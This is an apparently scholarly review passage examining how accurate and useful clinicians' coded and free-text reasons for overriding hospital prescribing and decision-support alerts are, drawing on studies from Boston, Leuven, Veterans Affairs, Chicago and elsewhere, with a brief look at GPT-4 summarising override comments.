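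That is only mildly reassuring about the Boston sample, because the "low" group still overrode 79% of its kidney alerts. The comparison is between people who override a lot and people who override nearly always. The low group did much better on metformin, a diabetes drug, with 14 of 26 overrides judged appropriate, against 11 of 53 in the other group. Cho and colleagues also measured whether overrides were clinically justified, and a prescriber whose overrides are justified can still forget to order blood tests.

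The 36% figure can't be used to estimate how many of the nearly 800,000 monitoring reasons in the ten-site counts were followed by monitoring, because those came from other hospitals with different software and patients. The Boston study shows that prescribers can select "will monitor" and then not monitor, and that in one group of heavy users this happened more than half the time.

### Claims that the patient tolerated the drug

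In 78 cases studied by Slight and colleagues, prescribers gave as their reason that the patient had already taken the drugs together. According to the results section, reviewers confirmed this in 63 of those cases, which leaves 15 without support. The abstract, however, gives 78 as the number of cases in which prescribers reported this reason "despite no evidence to confirm this".

The reviewers judged that a patient tolerated a drug combination if five half-lives of the more recently started drug had passed. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug. With regular doses, the amount in the blood levels off after about five half-lives, so an interaction should be near its full strength by then. This is a sensible test of whether the patient had been exposed to the combination for long enough, but it doesn't establish that the patient felt well or that anyone had asked.

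The 15 unconfirmed claims may still be true if a doctor outside the network prescribed one of the drugs. Slight and colleagues suggest that some prescribers may instead have picked the reason at random to get on with the order, and reviewers can't tell from a chart which happened.

In the kidney study, prescribers who overrode alerts mostly chose "Patient has tolerated this drug in the past", and reviewers judged only 58 of 180 such overrides (32%) appropriate. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 81% for interaction alerts, which is the share of claims that matched the record. The kidney reviewers also considered whether the patient's kidney function had been steady over the previous six months, and whether the prescriber had tried a substitute or a minimum dose. A patient may have tolerated metformin for years and still need to stop because their kidneys have since got worse.

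Cho and colleagues also found the reverse, overrides that were defensible but apparently not for the recorded reason. Prescribers answered 20 of the kidney alerts with "New evidence supports therapy of this type". Reviewers approved eight of those overrides because the patient's kidney function was close to the threshold, or because the prescriber had first tried another drug or started at the minimum dose, none of which is new evidence about a therapy.

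A hospital could have a computer check every tolerance claim against the record of doses given, instead of having a pharmacist read a few hundred charts. Masud and colleagues did most of what such a test would require when they linked each drug allergy alert in Alabama to the patient's earlier doses, but they did not test whether the override reasons were true. In 52% of all the alerts, the patient had received the same drug after the allergy was entered in the record.

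The check would still show only that the patient had received the drug. Masud and colleagues assume that a patient who received a drug without a recorded problem tolerated it, and they admit that this assumption can fail when a reaction is delayed, mild or missing from the notes. Some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can also cause a reaction in a patient who tolerated them before. At a hospital where clinicians override 99% of allergy alerts, many of the earlier doses must have followed an override, so a patient might look tolerant because several clinicians in a row dismissed the warning and nobody recorded what happened next.

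### Claims that the alert is wrong

"Inaccurate warning" should be the most useful coded reason for the people who maintain the software, because it identifies alerts they might fix. Rehr and colleagues tested it in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), which studied six intensive care units at one US academic hospital between June and November 2016. Clinicians there could override an alert without an explanation or choose one of six reasons, but they could not add a comment if they chose a reason.

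Clinicians selected "Inaccurate warning" for 268 of 26,501 overrides, or 1%. The researchers reviewed the 93 that concerned doses, drug allergies or drug interactions. A clinical pharmacist and a research assistant judged each case against criteria set beforehand, and a physician was available to settle disagreements.

| Type of alert | Overrides reviewed | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
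| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |
| **Total** | **93** | **61 (66%)** |

The appropriate overrides revealed faults in the alerts. Some dose alerts ignored that a patient was on dialysis. One patient's heparin allergy was recorded under a product that also contained saline, so an order for saline with potassium triggered an allergy alert. Another patient's bad reaction to seafood had been entered as an iodine allergy, so the software warned against amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine.

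Only five of the 40 appropriate allergy overrides were outright mismatches of this kind. In 30 others, the patient had a recorded allergy but had since tolerated the drug. One can call these alerts inaccurate, because the allergy entries were probably out of date, but "Patient tolerated before" was on the same menu and would have been more exact.

The result for drug interactions is probably less damning than it looks. The reviewers counted an override as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk, however rare the harm, and the researchers concede that almost any true interaction meets that standard. They could think of few interaction alerts that would count as inaccurate. Their example was a warning that an antacid taken by mouth would block an antibiotic given intravenously. Most of the 15 alerts concerned drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a measurement on a heart tracing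 that can signal a dangerous rhythm. Intensive care patients are closely monitored, so the clinicians may have meant that the warning wasn't useful, but under the reviewers' definition the reason they selected was wrong every time.

Rehr and colleagues argue that clinicians chose this reason deliberately. Only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode alerts used it, and even the resident who used it most chose it for only 39% of their overrides. This suggested to the researchers that nobody used it as a default. The five most frequent users also gave many other reasons, which fits that view.

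The inference is weaker than it looks. Giving a reason was optional, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 26,501 overrides had one. If most had none, "Inaccurate warning" could be a fairly common choice among clinicians who answered. The count of 22 clinicians may also leave out people who used the reason only for other types of alert, because the paper's breakdown of those clinicians by seniority adds up to the 93 reviewed overrides. The resident's 39% is a high rate. It amounts to 24 of about 62 overrides, and those 24 make up a quarter of the cases in the review. The resident may well have been choosing this reason out of habit, along with one or two other habitual answers.

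A better test would be whether the reason picks out bad alerts more reliably than chance. That requires knowing how often allergy overrides are appropriate when the clinician gives some other reason, or none. According to an AHRQ PSNet summary of another study of allergy alerts, more than 96% of overrides were appropriate across all reasons. Since 83% is lower than that, a hospital looking for faulty allergy alerts might do as well by sampling overrides at random. The comparison is rough, because standards differ so much between reviewers. In Riyadh, Alsaidan and colleagues' pharmacists approved only 23 of 37 overrides of drug allergy alerts. Rehr and colleagues did not have the same reviewers judge a sample of overrides with other reasons from the same units, which could have settled the question.

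Of the 48 allergy entries that clinicians had in effect called wrong, somebody corrected only one during the patient's stay in intensive care, by removing the salt water from the heparin allergy. The others remained, so the next person to order the drug would presumably see the same alert. The hospital's previous software had made correction easier. If a clinician chose a reason to the effect that the patient did not have the allergy and the clinician would remove it, the software offered to delete the entry. Rehr and colleagues think restoring this feature would help.

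### A hospital where the reasons mostly held up

Clinicians at University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium, seem to have given much more accurate reasons. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes alerts there for very severe interactions. To override one, a prescriber had to type a reason and confirm it with a password. Pharmacists reviewed overrides as part of their daily work and contacted the treating physician if they thought something needed to change.

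More than half of the 14,320 override reasons reviewed between 2019 and 2021 concerned patients with orders for two blood thinners. Taking both at once can cause major bleeding, but hospitals often switch patients from one to the other, for example around an operation. The software looked for interacting drugs within seven days on either side of the new order, so it raised an alert even when the patient would stop one drug before starting the next. Prescribers mostly answered "no concurrent therapy". Of the 8,159 overrides for this interaction, the pharmacists found 88 (1.1%) in which the patient was due to get both drugs at the same time. The physicians accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88 cases.

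"No concurrent therapy" is among the easiest reasons to get right, because it describes the current orders and doesn't require the prescriber to remember past prescriptions or do anything later. It was also the obvious answer to an alert that was wrong so often that a prescriber who typed it without looking would have been right about 99 times in 100. Van De Sijpe and colleagues suspect that the 88 came about because prescribers had dismissed so many false alarms that they typed the usual phrase even when the alarm was real.

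The pharmacists also reviewed 3,959 overrides of alerts about two drugs that lengthen the QT interval. Prescribers had written, among other things, that the patient's interval was normal or that they were monitoring it. The pharmacists intervened in 146 cases (3.7%) because the interval was too long or because nobody had recorded one while the patient was taking both drugs. At first sight, monitoring looks far better here than in Boston.

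But the pharmacists were looking for patients who needed help, so a false reason that did no harm would not have prompted them to write to anyone. A prescriber could also override the alert, order the heart tracing an hour later and have the result in the chart by the time a pharmacist looked. Van De Sijpe and colleagues say they did not analyze the typed reasons thoroughly, so the number of false ones is unknown. They treat the 96.8% of overrides that needed no advice as appropriate, and note that researchers who read charts afterwards found much lower rates of appropriate overrides. Nanji and colleagues, for example, found a rate of 62% among hospital inpatients. Some of the difference must come from the method.

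Leuven's arrangement has a clear advantage over a retrospective study because the pharmacists checked the reasons while the patients were still in the hospital. The whole service, which also covered other prescribing problems, took about half of one full-time post.

### Blank answers

Even when a prescriber records no reason, reviewers can look for one in the chart. In the Boston study, prescribers chose "Other" and typed nothing for 80 overrides, and the reviewers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them. In 47 cases the patient had been prescribed both drugs before, so the prescriber could have selected the tolerance reason. Slight and colleagues conclude that prescribers who leave the reason blank may still have good clinical reasoning.

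The 88% in this group is higher than for any reason that prescribers selected, but the test was much easier. A blank response passed if the reviewer could find anything that might explain the order, whereas a promise to check the INR passed only if the chart contained an INR order within three weeks. A plausible reason in the notes also doesn't prove that the prescriber had it in mind when the alert appeared. The finding is good evidence against treating every blank as a thoughtless override, but it shows little more.

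Overrides with the reason left blank look worse in evidence from another kind of alert. Hospitals keep a formulary, a list of the drugs they normally stock, and the software may warn a prescriber who orders a drug that isn't on it. *Development of an algorithm to assess appropriateness of overriding alerts* (Her, Seger and colleagues, 2016) examined 5,000 overrides of these alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. A pharmacist and a physician sorted the prescribers' reasons into categories, and the team used the results to build a step-by-step procedure for judging whether an override was appropriate.

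In *The frequency of inappropriate nonformulary medication alert overrides in the inpatient setting* (Her, Amato and colleagues, 2016), two pharmacists used this kind of procedure and the patients' charts to judge 206 overrides from 2012. They rated about 17% inappropriate, most often because the prescriber had not first tried a drug from the hospital's list. Overrides with blank reasons were more likely to be inappropriate.

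The two findings are compatible. If 17% of all overrides are inappropriate, the rate among overrides with a blank reason could be twice that, and most of them would still be appropriate. A blank reason may therefore be a useful warning sign across thousands of overrides but nearly worthless as evidence about one doctor's decision. The alerts also have different requirements. A prescriber who orders an unlisted drug is supposed to have tried a listed one, and the chart will usually show whether they did.

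### Exceptions to quality measures

Clinicians also record reasons in software in other settings, and some of those reasons are easier to check. Quality measures are standards for routine care, such as giving a particular drug to patients with heart disease. When a patient seems not to have received that care, the software may alert the physician, who can record a medical exception, a clinical reason why the standard should not apply.

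Persell and colleagues had a peer panel review the medical exceptions that physicians recorded at one US center in 2008, which covered 16 quality measures for heart disease, heart failure, diabetes and preventive care. Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010) reports that physicians recorded 650 exceptions in seven months. For 36 of these (5.5%), they had used the tool without any medical reason. The panel judged 93.6% of the remaining 614 appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain.

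This is far better than the result for the Boston promises, but preventive care, such as screening, raised the overall figure considerably. Preventive services accounted for more than half of the 614 exceptions, and the panel rejected only two of those preventive-care exceptions. For heart disease, heart failure and diabetes together, it approved 241 of 278, or 87%. Like the reviewers of drug alerts, the panel was also judging whether each exception was medically appropriate, which is different from whether each stated fact was true.

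A closer test of fact comes from the 78 cases in which the physician recorded that the patient did not have the diagnosis that triggered the alert. Cardiovascular Business' *AIM* reports that reviewers disagreed with the physician 10.2% of the time and were uncertain 2.6% of the time. The article doesn't specify which exceptions these percentages cover, but they can't apply to all 614, and they match eight and two of the 78. If that reading is right, the reviewers accepted 68 of the 78 statements, or 87%.

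The kind of claim physicians recorded probably explains much of the difference from Boston. Recording that a patient doesn't have diabetes requires no further action, whereas "will monitor" becomes true only if somebody acts on it later. Physicians may also take more care over an exception if they expect colleagues to read it, although it is unclear from the published summaries how much they knew about the review.

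The panel also told physicians about inappropriate exceptions, and in 8 of 19 cases the physicians changed the patient's treatment. Each case took less than five minutes to review, but the panel reviewed 65 cases for every change in care. Persell and colleagues concluded that the process was too inefficient to sustain, and cautioned that the results might be different if money depended on the measures.

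### Laboratory values typed into an imaging alert

The cleanest comparison with the chart uses the result of a blood test called the D-dimer. When emergency physicians suspect a blood clot in the lungs, they may order a CT scan of the blood vessels there. If a low-risk patient has a normal D-dimer, a clot is unlikely enough that guidelines advise against the scan. The ordering software at Brigham and Women's Hospital prompted physicians to enter the D-dimer result themselves. If a low-risk patient's result was normal, the software recommended not scanning. If there was no result yet, it recommended ordering the test or waiting for the result. If the physician entered a high result, the order went through.

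Gupta, Raja and colleagues (2014), in *Examining clinical decision support integrity*, compared these entries with the laboratory's own results for 1,296 patients in 2011. The entry was accurate for 1,175 of them (90.7%). In 55 orders (4.2%), the error meant that the physician saw no alert.

Ridley's *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support software* reports that in 15 of the 55 orders, the physician entered a high D-dimer when the laboratory had already reported a normal one. In the other 40, the physician indicated that nobody had ordered the test, although the laboratory returned a normal result. Physicians later canceled 21 of the 55 scans, and the other 34 found no clots.

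Gupta told Ridley he was surprised that so few errors could be attempts to game the software. But the 4.2% may understate how common gaming was, because a physician had a motive to enter false data only if a true entry would have held up the scan. That could happen with a low-risk patient whose D-dimer was normal or not yet available, but not with a high-risk patient or one with a high D-dimer. The published summaries don't give the number of patients whose scans the software would have held up, but it was presumably well below 1,296, which would put the error rate among them above 4.2%.

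Of the 121 errors, 66 made no difference to the order and the rest helped the physician avoid an alert. No physician seems to have made a mistake that triggered an unwarranted alert and left it uncorrected. This one-sided pattern could come from deliberate misreporting or from honest error. A physician who mistyped a value and got an unexpected warning would probably notice and fix it, while one whose mistake let the order through would have no reason to look again. The researchers had no data on motive.

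They suggest that the software could fill in the laboratory result itself, which would remove both the typing errors and the temptation. That works for a D-dimer because the hospital already has the number. It would also work for some override reasons, such as a claim that the patient received the same drug last year. When the prescriber selects a promise to monitor, the nearest equivalent would be for the software to order the test.

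## What clinicians type: studies of free-text reasons

A prescriber who types a reason can record details that no menu offers, such as yesterday's potassium level or the name of the specialist handling the problem. She can also type a single letter just to get past the alert. Several research teams have read large numbers of these comments to find out what they contain and whether anyone else can use them.

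### Half of the required answers were blank

Grizzle and colleagues studied six Veterans Affairs centers where prescribers overrode 291,890 drug interaction alerts between July 2003 and June 2004. Critical alerts required a typed reason, but the system accepted a space. After the researchers merged identical answers about the same pair of drugs, 15,848 distinct reasons remained. Two pharmacists sorted these into 14 categories and judged whether each would be useful to the pharmacist who had to approve the order.

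Prescribers left the field blank for 53% of critical alerts. The paper reports that 20% of the reasons for critical alerts were useful, and also that about 43% were. Both figures describe the same result. Out of 100 critical overrides, 47 came with some text, and the raters found 43% of those 47, or 20, useful. The 20% tells a pharmacist how often a critical order will arrive with a helpful explanation, while the 43% is a better measure of what prescribers write when they write anything. (The paper's conclusion muddles this by stating that physicians gave a reason 53% of the time.)

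The paper has probably also reversed the shares of critical alerts and "significant" alerts, the milder class. It reports that critical alerts made up 72% of all overrides and significant alerts 28%. Only 4% of the significant alerts had a reason, since the software did not normally ask for one. With those shares, about 65% of all overrides would have had no reason, but the discussion gives 84%, which is the result if 28% were critical and 72% significant. The researchers also write that a more generous rating rule would raise overall usefulness only to 7.7%, but the published shares would already put it at about 15%. If the shares are reversed, the centers had roughly 82,000 critical overrides, not 210,000. Percentages calculated among critical alerts alone would stay the same.

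The raters saw only the typed words, but a pharmacist at Veterans Affairs could open the patient's record, and a terse reason might have been enough to help them find the missing details there. The rating was also difficult. Before discussion, the two raters agreed almost 92% of the time, but kappa for usefulness was only 0.42 in the first round. The final kappa was 0.86, presumably because they had talked through their differences.

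At four of the six centers, the three most common categories were, in order, no reason, "patient has been taking combination", and "patient being monitored". At the other two, the second most common was "prescriber aware of interaction", which gives no information about the patient. In about half of the "has been taking" answers, clinicians added that the patient had tolerated the drugs or had no problems with them.

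Grizzle and colleagues suggest that one reason prescribers left so many fields blank may be that they saw the alert as a private aid to their own decision, not as a way to message the pharmacist. Many of the alerts were also hard to take seriously because the software matched drugs by generic name and ignored their form, so it could warn about an interaction between a tablet and a skin cream. Veterans Affairs later removed most topical drugs from the interaction alerts. The researchers also propose that once a prescriber has given an acceptable reason for a patient, the software should stop repeating the alert on refills. This would give prescribers an incentive to write something sensible the first time.

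### Messages that nobody receives

At Veterans Affairs the pharmacist received the comment, but elsewhere clinicians sometimes write to colleagues who are never sent what they wrote. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from an alert that appears when somebody orders a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan for a patient with a metal implant. Clinicians occasionally type "implant is MRI compatible" or "please discuss with patient". The software does not send these comments to the technologists or radiologists who handle the scan, although most users of the record could look them up.

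According to *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019), users put information for other people into fields whose contents never reach them, so nobody acts on it. That paper cites *Alert override reasons: a failure to communicate* (Chused, Kuperman and Stetson, 2008) for this observation.

A clinician who types a comment may think the message has been sent, as with the coded reason "Defer to pharmacist". Leaving the field blank doesn't create that impression. The hospital's software team does read the MRI comments, but it reads them the next day to improve the alert, and the patient may have had the scan by then.

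### Angry comments and broken alerts

At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student researcher reviewing overrides noticed that some comments expressed strong frustration. Aaron and colleagues looked into a few of the alerts concerned and found that the frustration was justified. They then checked systematically, using comments that clinicians typed between May 2015 and March 2017 on alerts produced by the hospitals' own rules, the logic that decides when an alert appears. One rule, for instance, advised a potassium test for any patient on the heart drug digoxin who had not had one in 90 days.

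Of the 282 rules that had produced an alert, 120 had at least ten comments each, for a total of 36,369 comments. One researcher read up to 50 comments per rule, 4,868 in all, and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. A second researcher reviewed the findings. They called a rule broken if at least one alert appeared contrary to the rule's stated logic. They called it improvable if the logic worked as written but didn't account for an important fact in at least one patient's chart.

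Aaron and colleagues found 62 broken rules, 13 improvable ones and 45 with neither fault. The 75 faulty rules made up 63% of those they examined and 27% of all the active rules. They describe this as a lower bound, since nobody examined the rules with few or no comments. One confirmed misfire was enough to make a rule "broken", so a rule that was right 49 times out of 50 would be in the same group as one that was nearly always wrong.

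Some of the faults were large, though. The digoxin rule misfired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (damaged blood cells had spoiled the sample) in place of a number. Clinicians objected with comments such as "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" (K is potassium). After the repair, the rule's alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database listed carvedilol in a separate class. Comments on that rule included "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". A third rule prompted clinicians to check blood levels of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, in patients who were using it only as eye drops.

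In the carvedilol case, the insult and the drug name were responses to the same alert, but programmers could work out where to look only from the drug name. The insult was still somewhat useful as a sign that the alert needed checking.

Reading thousands of comments takes time, so Aaron and colleagues tested three ways for a computer to rank the rules with the faulty ones first. For this test, they counted both broken and improvable rules as faulty.

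The simplest method ranked rules by the number of comments divided by the number of times the alert had appeared. The second used a list of words, phrases and punctuation that seemed to indicate annoyance. The researchers started with a short list, searched the comments for matches, added other annoyed expressions they found in the results, and dropped any that matched too many calm comments. A rule's score was the share of its comments that matched the list.

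The third method was a Naive Bayes classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples. A researcher read ten comments for each rule and marked each one as worth investigating or not. The program counted how often each word and each pair of neighboring words appeared in the two groups. For a new comment, it multiplied each group's overall frequency by the frequency within that group of each word and pair in the comment, then assigned the comment to the group with the larger product. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as if they occurred independently. A rule's score was the share of its comments that the program classified as worth investigating.

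| Ranking method | Faulty rules in top 10 | In top 20 | In top 30 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | about 6 | 12 or 13 | about 19 | 0.5 |
| Comment frequency | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
| Word list | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Naive Bayes | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. Ranking rules by comment frequency did no better than chance, and the top 20 contained fewer faulty rules than a random list would. One likely reason is that clinicians also use the comment field for ordinary documentation. A sound rule may collect many comments because legitimate exceptions to it are common.

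The other two methods did moderately better than chance. So many of the rules were faulty that 20 picked at random would include 12 or 13 faulty ones, compared with 16 or 17 in the top 20 from the better methods. Both methods may do worse at another hospital. The researchers tested the word list on the same comments they had searched to build it. They also concede that the methods predict which rules someone reading the comments would want to investigate, which is only a proxy for which rules are faulty. Neither method would find a broken rule that clinicians tolerated without comment.

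Since comments averaged 25 characters, the hospitals decided that people could read them all. They dropped the classifier, which had needed much more labeling for almost the same result, and started sending the team that maintains the rules a daily email of every new comment, with the cranky ones highlighted.

### Three more years of comments

Rubins and colleagues studied override comments at the same organization, by then called Mass General Brigham, and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The study excluded drug interaction alerts and other medication warnings. From January 2019 to June 2022, clinicians at the two institutions typed 623,270 comments. They commented on only 1.8% of alerts at Mass General Brigham and 0.9% at Vanderbilt.

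An alert warned anesthesiologists that a patient about to have heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker, but a clinician commented that the patient had. The drug was carvedilol, which was missing from this alert's list of beta blockers too. The comment led the team to add it, and the alert then appeared 97% less often.

Both organizations also put small smiling, neutral and frowning faces on their alerts, which opened a separate feedback page. Clinicians left only 2,639 comments there, but more of what they wrote was about the alert because the page made its purpose clear. The feedback also reached the team faster. When someone accidentally released a test version of a drug warning that fired for every adult patient, frowning faces began to arrive within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the error within four hours. Override comments would have reached them the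 next day. Frowns without text didn't help, because nobody could tell what had annoyed the clinician.

The researchers sorted 100 comments of each kind but published only the combined percentages. In the largest group, 22%, clinicians gave a clinical exception or other reason for overriding, such as "Patient discharging today". In 19%, they reported that the alert had fired wrongly, and in 14%, that it had gone to the wrong person. In another 12%, the clinician knew something that the software could not read from the record, such as what a patient had told them.

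Hospitals can look for faulty alerts without reading comments. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Mayo Clinic charted overrides over six months and took the worst cases to a panel of more than thirty experts. In April 2023, overrides rose sharply for an alert about patients whose isolation precautions did not match their infection. The dashboards showed the rise but not its cause, and the panel did not know the alert. One group of staff checked the alert's logic and found no error. Another group found several contributing factors, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19 around that time.

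A few typed complaints might have provided that clue sooner. Aaron and colleagues point out that comments can also expose a rule that has been wrong from its first day, whereas a chart of alert counts shows only changes. Neither approach works well for finding alerts that should have appeared but didn't, because clinicians can't comment on a warning they never saw.

### What the doctor knew and the software did not

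*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in kidney disease that appeared 1,243 times at primary care clinics. Doctors overrode it 742 times and typed 98 comments when they did. They chose "Other" as the reason only 81 times, so at least 17 comments came from doctors who had chosen a specific reason from the menu.

The alert usually recommended starting or increasing a blood pressure drug, often an ACE inhibitor. Some doctors explained why that drug was dangerous for the patient: "angioedema to ACE!" (severe swelling), "h/o hyperK" (a history of high potassium) or "aki" (acute kidney injury). The software had a separate version of the alert for patients with a recorded ACE inhibitor allergy, which recommended a different drug. The reaction described as "angioedema to ACE!" may therefore have been missing from the patient's allergy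 list, and typing it into the override field would not have added it there.

Other doctors disputed the facts behind the alert, which identified kidney disease from laboratory values and high blood pressure from clinic readings. One doctor typed "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease). Others wrote "home BP excellent" or "white coat syndrome", meaning that the patient's pressure rises only at the clinic. The menu included none of these clinical reasons, which anyone could check.

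A few comments had nothing to do with the patient's blood pressure. The alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart, and one doctor answered "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Another demanded, in capitals, that somebody eliminate an alert that prevented a visit from starting. The researchers agree that the timing was a major design problem. The standard recommendation was 5 milligrams of lisinopril for patients not yet on that type of drug, and at least one doctor who overrode the alert barely disagreed with it, writing that the patient would start on 5 milligrams with careful monitoring.

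The researchers sorted the comments by the "Five Rights" rather than carrying out a formal qualitative analysis. This checklist asks whether decision support gives suitable information to the person who needs it, and whether the format, the channel and the timing suit the work. The checklist was made for judging alerts and is awkward for sorting comments. The researchers put "Pt refuses", which records a patient's decision, in the same group as "x", which gives no information.

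### Reasons written for colleagues to read

An accountable justification alert is based on the idea that clinicians might write more carefully if they knew who would read their reasons. It prompts a clinician who is about to go against a guideline to type a reason, which then appears in the patient's record for colleagues to see. If the clinician types nothing, the record shows that no justification was given.

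*A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* examines 560 free-text reasons that 50 primary care clinicians at a Chicago health system typed in 2019. The reasons came from three pilot projects. One aimed to reduce opioid prescribing, one risky drug combinations and doses in older patients, and one unnecessary prostate and urine tests in older patients. Clinicians gave a reason for 76% of the opioid alerts, 42% of the drug-risk alerts and 21% of the testing alerts. For the other alerts, they entered no reason, and the record noted this.

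The reasons had three main themes. Many clinicians named a diagnosis or symptom, such as "anxiety" or "acute pain". Others gave context, such as that the prescription was short or that the patient had already tried four other treatments. A third group mentioned a conversation with the patient, sometimes in detail and sometimes with just the word "discussed".

A diagnosis alone is a weak reason for overriding these alerts. "Anxiety" explains what the drug is for, but the alert was about whether its risks were acceptable in an older person. "Has tried 4 other therapies" is much better because it addresses the obvious objection that the patient could try something else first, and a colleague could check it in the chart.

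Three physicians rated each of the 560 reasons from 1 (likely appropriate) to 9 (likely inappropriate). They had to discuss 391 because their scores differed too much, and they finally rated 65% as uncertain. Like the pharmacists at Veterans Affairs, they judged the typed words without the chart, so the result mainly reflects how much a short comment can convey, not how many of the decisions were doubtful.

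The reasons averaged 28.7 characters, or about five words. Those typed at Partners, where clinicians weren't told that colleagues would see their reasons, averaged 25. The alerts and clinicians were different, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little sign that clinicians write at length when colleagues can see what they type. Visibility may still make them think or cancel the order, but comment length doesn't measure those effects.

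The Chicago researchers suggest that these texts could help measure individual clinicians' performance, since some may persistently give strong reasons and others weak ones. Because 65% of the ratings were uncertain, such a measure would partly reward good note-writing. The researchers also suggest that alerts could list common poor reasons and label them as such. Clinicians might then reconsider the order, but they might also just learn which phrases to avoid.

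The simplest suggestion is to use the reasons to correct the alerts. Some clinicians who ordered a test had typed a diagnosis, such as specific urinary symptoms, that would have prevented the alert if they had entered it in the patient's diagnosis list.

### Telling a reason from a way past the screen

Clinicians use the same field to report something about the patient and to type whatever gets them past the screen, so a count of completed fields doesn't distinguish the two kinds of comment. One rough test is whether the comment could be false. "K is 4.3" is false if the laboratory reported 2.9, and "Not PCP" is false if the person typing is the patient's primary care physician. Nothing in a chart could show that "x" is false, and the same is true of most of what physicians typed at the Riyadh hospitals that Alsaidan and colleagues studied.

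Length is a poor substitute for this test. A filter that discards entries under four letters would remove "Aki", a serious medical reason, along with random keystrokes. It would keep "benefits outweigh risk", the most common generic phrase in the Chicago study, although that phrase would fit almost any patient and almost any drug.

Many comments are somewhere in between. "Discussed" is either true or false, but a reviewer who finds no note of the conversation can't tell which. "Done" might refer to a blood test or a conversation. "Prescriber aware of interaction" is nearly always true by the time somebody types it, because the alert has just shown them the interaction.

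A comment that passes the test may still be wrong. Aaron and colleagues checked comments against charts but published results by rule rather than by comment, so the share of typed facts that were true remains unknown. This hardly affects alert maintenance, because one true complaint is enough to reveal a fault, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to use a typed reason as evidence about one patient.

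### The cost of reading them

At Mass General Brigham, a team that includes two physicians, two data scientists and four senior analysts spends about an hour per working day reading override comments, plus up to half an hour on cases that need a closer look. Clinicians there typed 393,444 comments in the 41 months of the study, or around 440 per working day. That leaves about eight seconds for each comment, which is enough time to spot a complaint but not to open a chart. Rubins and colleagues acknowledge that other health systems may not be able to review comments this way.

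Abbreviations make free-text reasons harder to sort automatically. Clinicians write "h/o" and "ho" for "history of", "pt" for "patient" and "K" for potassium, and a search for "hyperkalemia" (high potassium) would miss "hyperK". A word list built for one hospital's abbreviations could easily miss those used at another.

Comments can also contain information that their readers should not see. Some clinicians typed their passwords into the override field, perhaps because they mistook it for the box where certain orders require a second signature. Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt now use an automatic screen that removes likely passwords before the comments go out by email. Names and medical details are harder to remove because they are often what the comment is about. A hospital therefore can't share its comments with a software vendor or an outside researcher as freely as it could share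 ordinary feedback.

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are an obvious tool for short, misspelled, repetitive text. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, ran an early test at Vanderbilt with comments from September 2022 to September 2023. For each of eight alerts, two physicians and OpenAI's GPT-4 each wrote a summary of the comments. Five decision-support experts rated all 24 summaries from 1 to 5 for clarity, completeness, accuracy and usefulness.

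GPT-4 wrote five of the eight highest-rated summaries, although it wrote only a third of the total. The experts rated its summaries significantly higher than the physicians' for completeness and usefulness, and about the same for clarity and accuracy. The abstract gives one pair of averages for the difference, 3.4 against 2.7, so even GPT-4's summaries were some way from top marks. The study shows that the task was already feasible in 2024, but it used only eight alerts and five raters, and newer models have long overtaken GPT-4, so it doesn't show how well a current model would do.

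Summaries, even good ones, may also be unsuitable for some purposes. A summary brings out what many people said, but a single comment from one clinician led to the repair of the bypass surgery alert. A model that condensed hundreds of complaints into "users find this alert unnecessary" could be accurate and still omit the only comment that explained the fault. For maintenance, a model might be more useful if it read every comment, picked out each claim about a patient, and compared it with the chart and the rule, as Aaron and colleagues did by hand for 4,868 comments. The model would need access to patient records, which raises the privacy problem again.

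A more ambitious proposal is to use overrides to train AI. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) argues that earlier research used overrides to evaluate alerts, or tried to predict and suppress overrides, but did not learn from them. Developers often train AI systems with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices which of two responses they prefer. An override could supply such a choice without anyone having to ask for it, because the clinician turned down one action and took another.

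Typed comments suggest why overrides need to be interpreted carefully. A doctor who overrides a recommendation because the patient once had angioedema has rejected the treatment. But a doctor may also type "This alert has nothing to do with me", which expresses no view on the treatment. A model that learned from the overrides alone would count both as the same preference.

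## How the wording and format of the question change the answer

Physicians may give different reasons for overriding the same alert depending on whether the software offers a list or an empty text field. The most direct evidence comes from a natural experiment. Seidling, Paterno and colleagues (2010), in *Coded entry versus free-text and alert overrides*, compared two inpatient prescribing systems that took their drug interaction alerts from the same database. One system asked for a coded reason and the other for a free-text reason. The researchers included only alerts that appeared at both sites and that physicians had to acknowledge, a total of 15,636 in one year.

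The coded reasons matched the typed ones only 46% of the time. Physicians at the site with a text field gave many reasons that were missing from the coded site's list. They often wrote that the alert was inappropriate and explained why. A physician at the coded site whose objection wasn't on the list had to pick something else, so the log would contain a reason she didn't hold.

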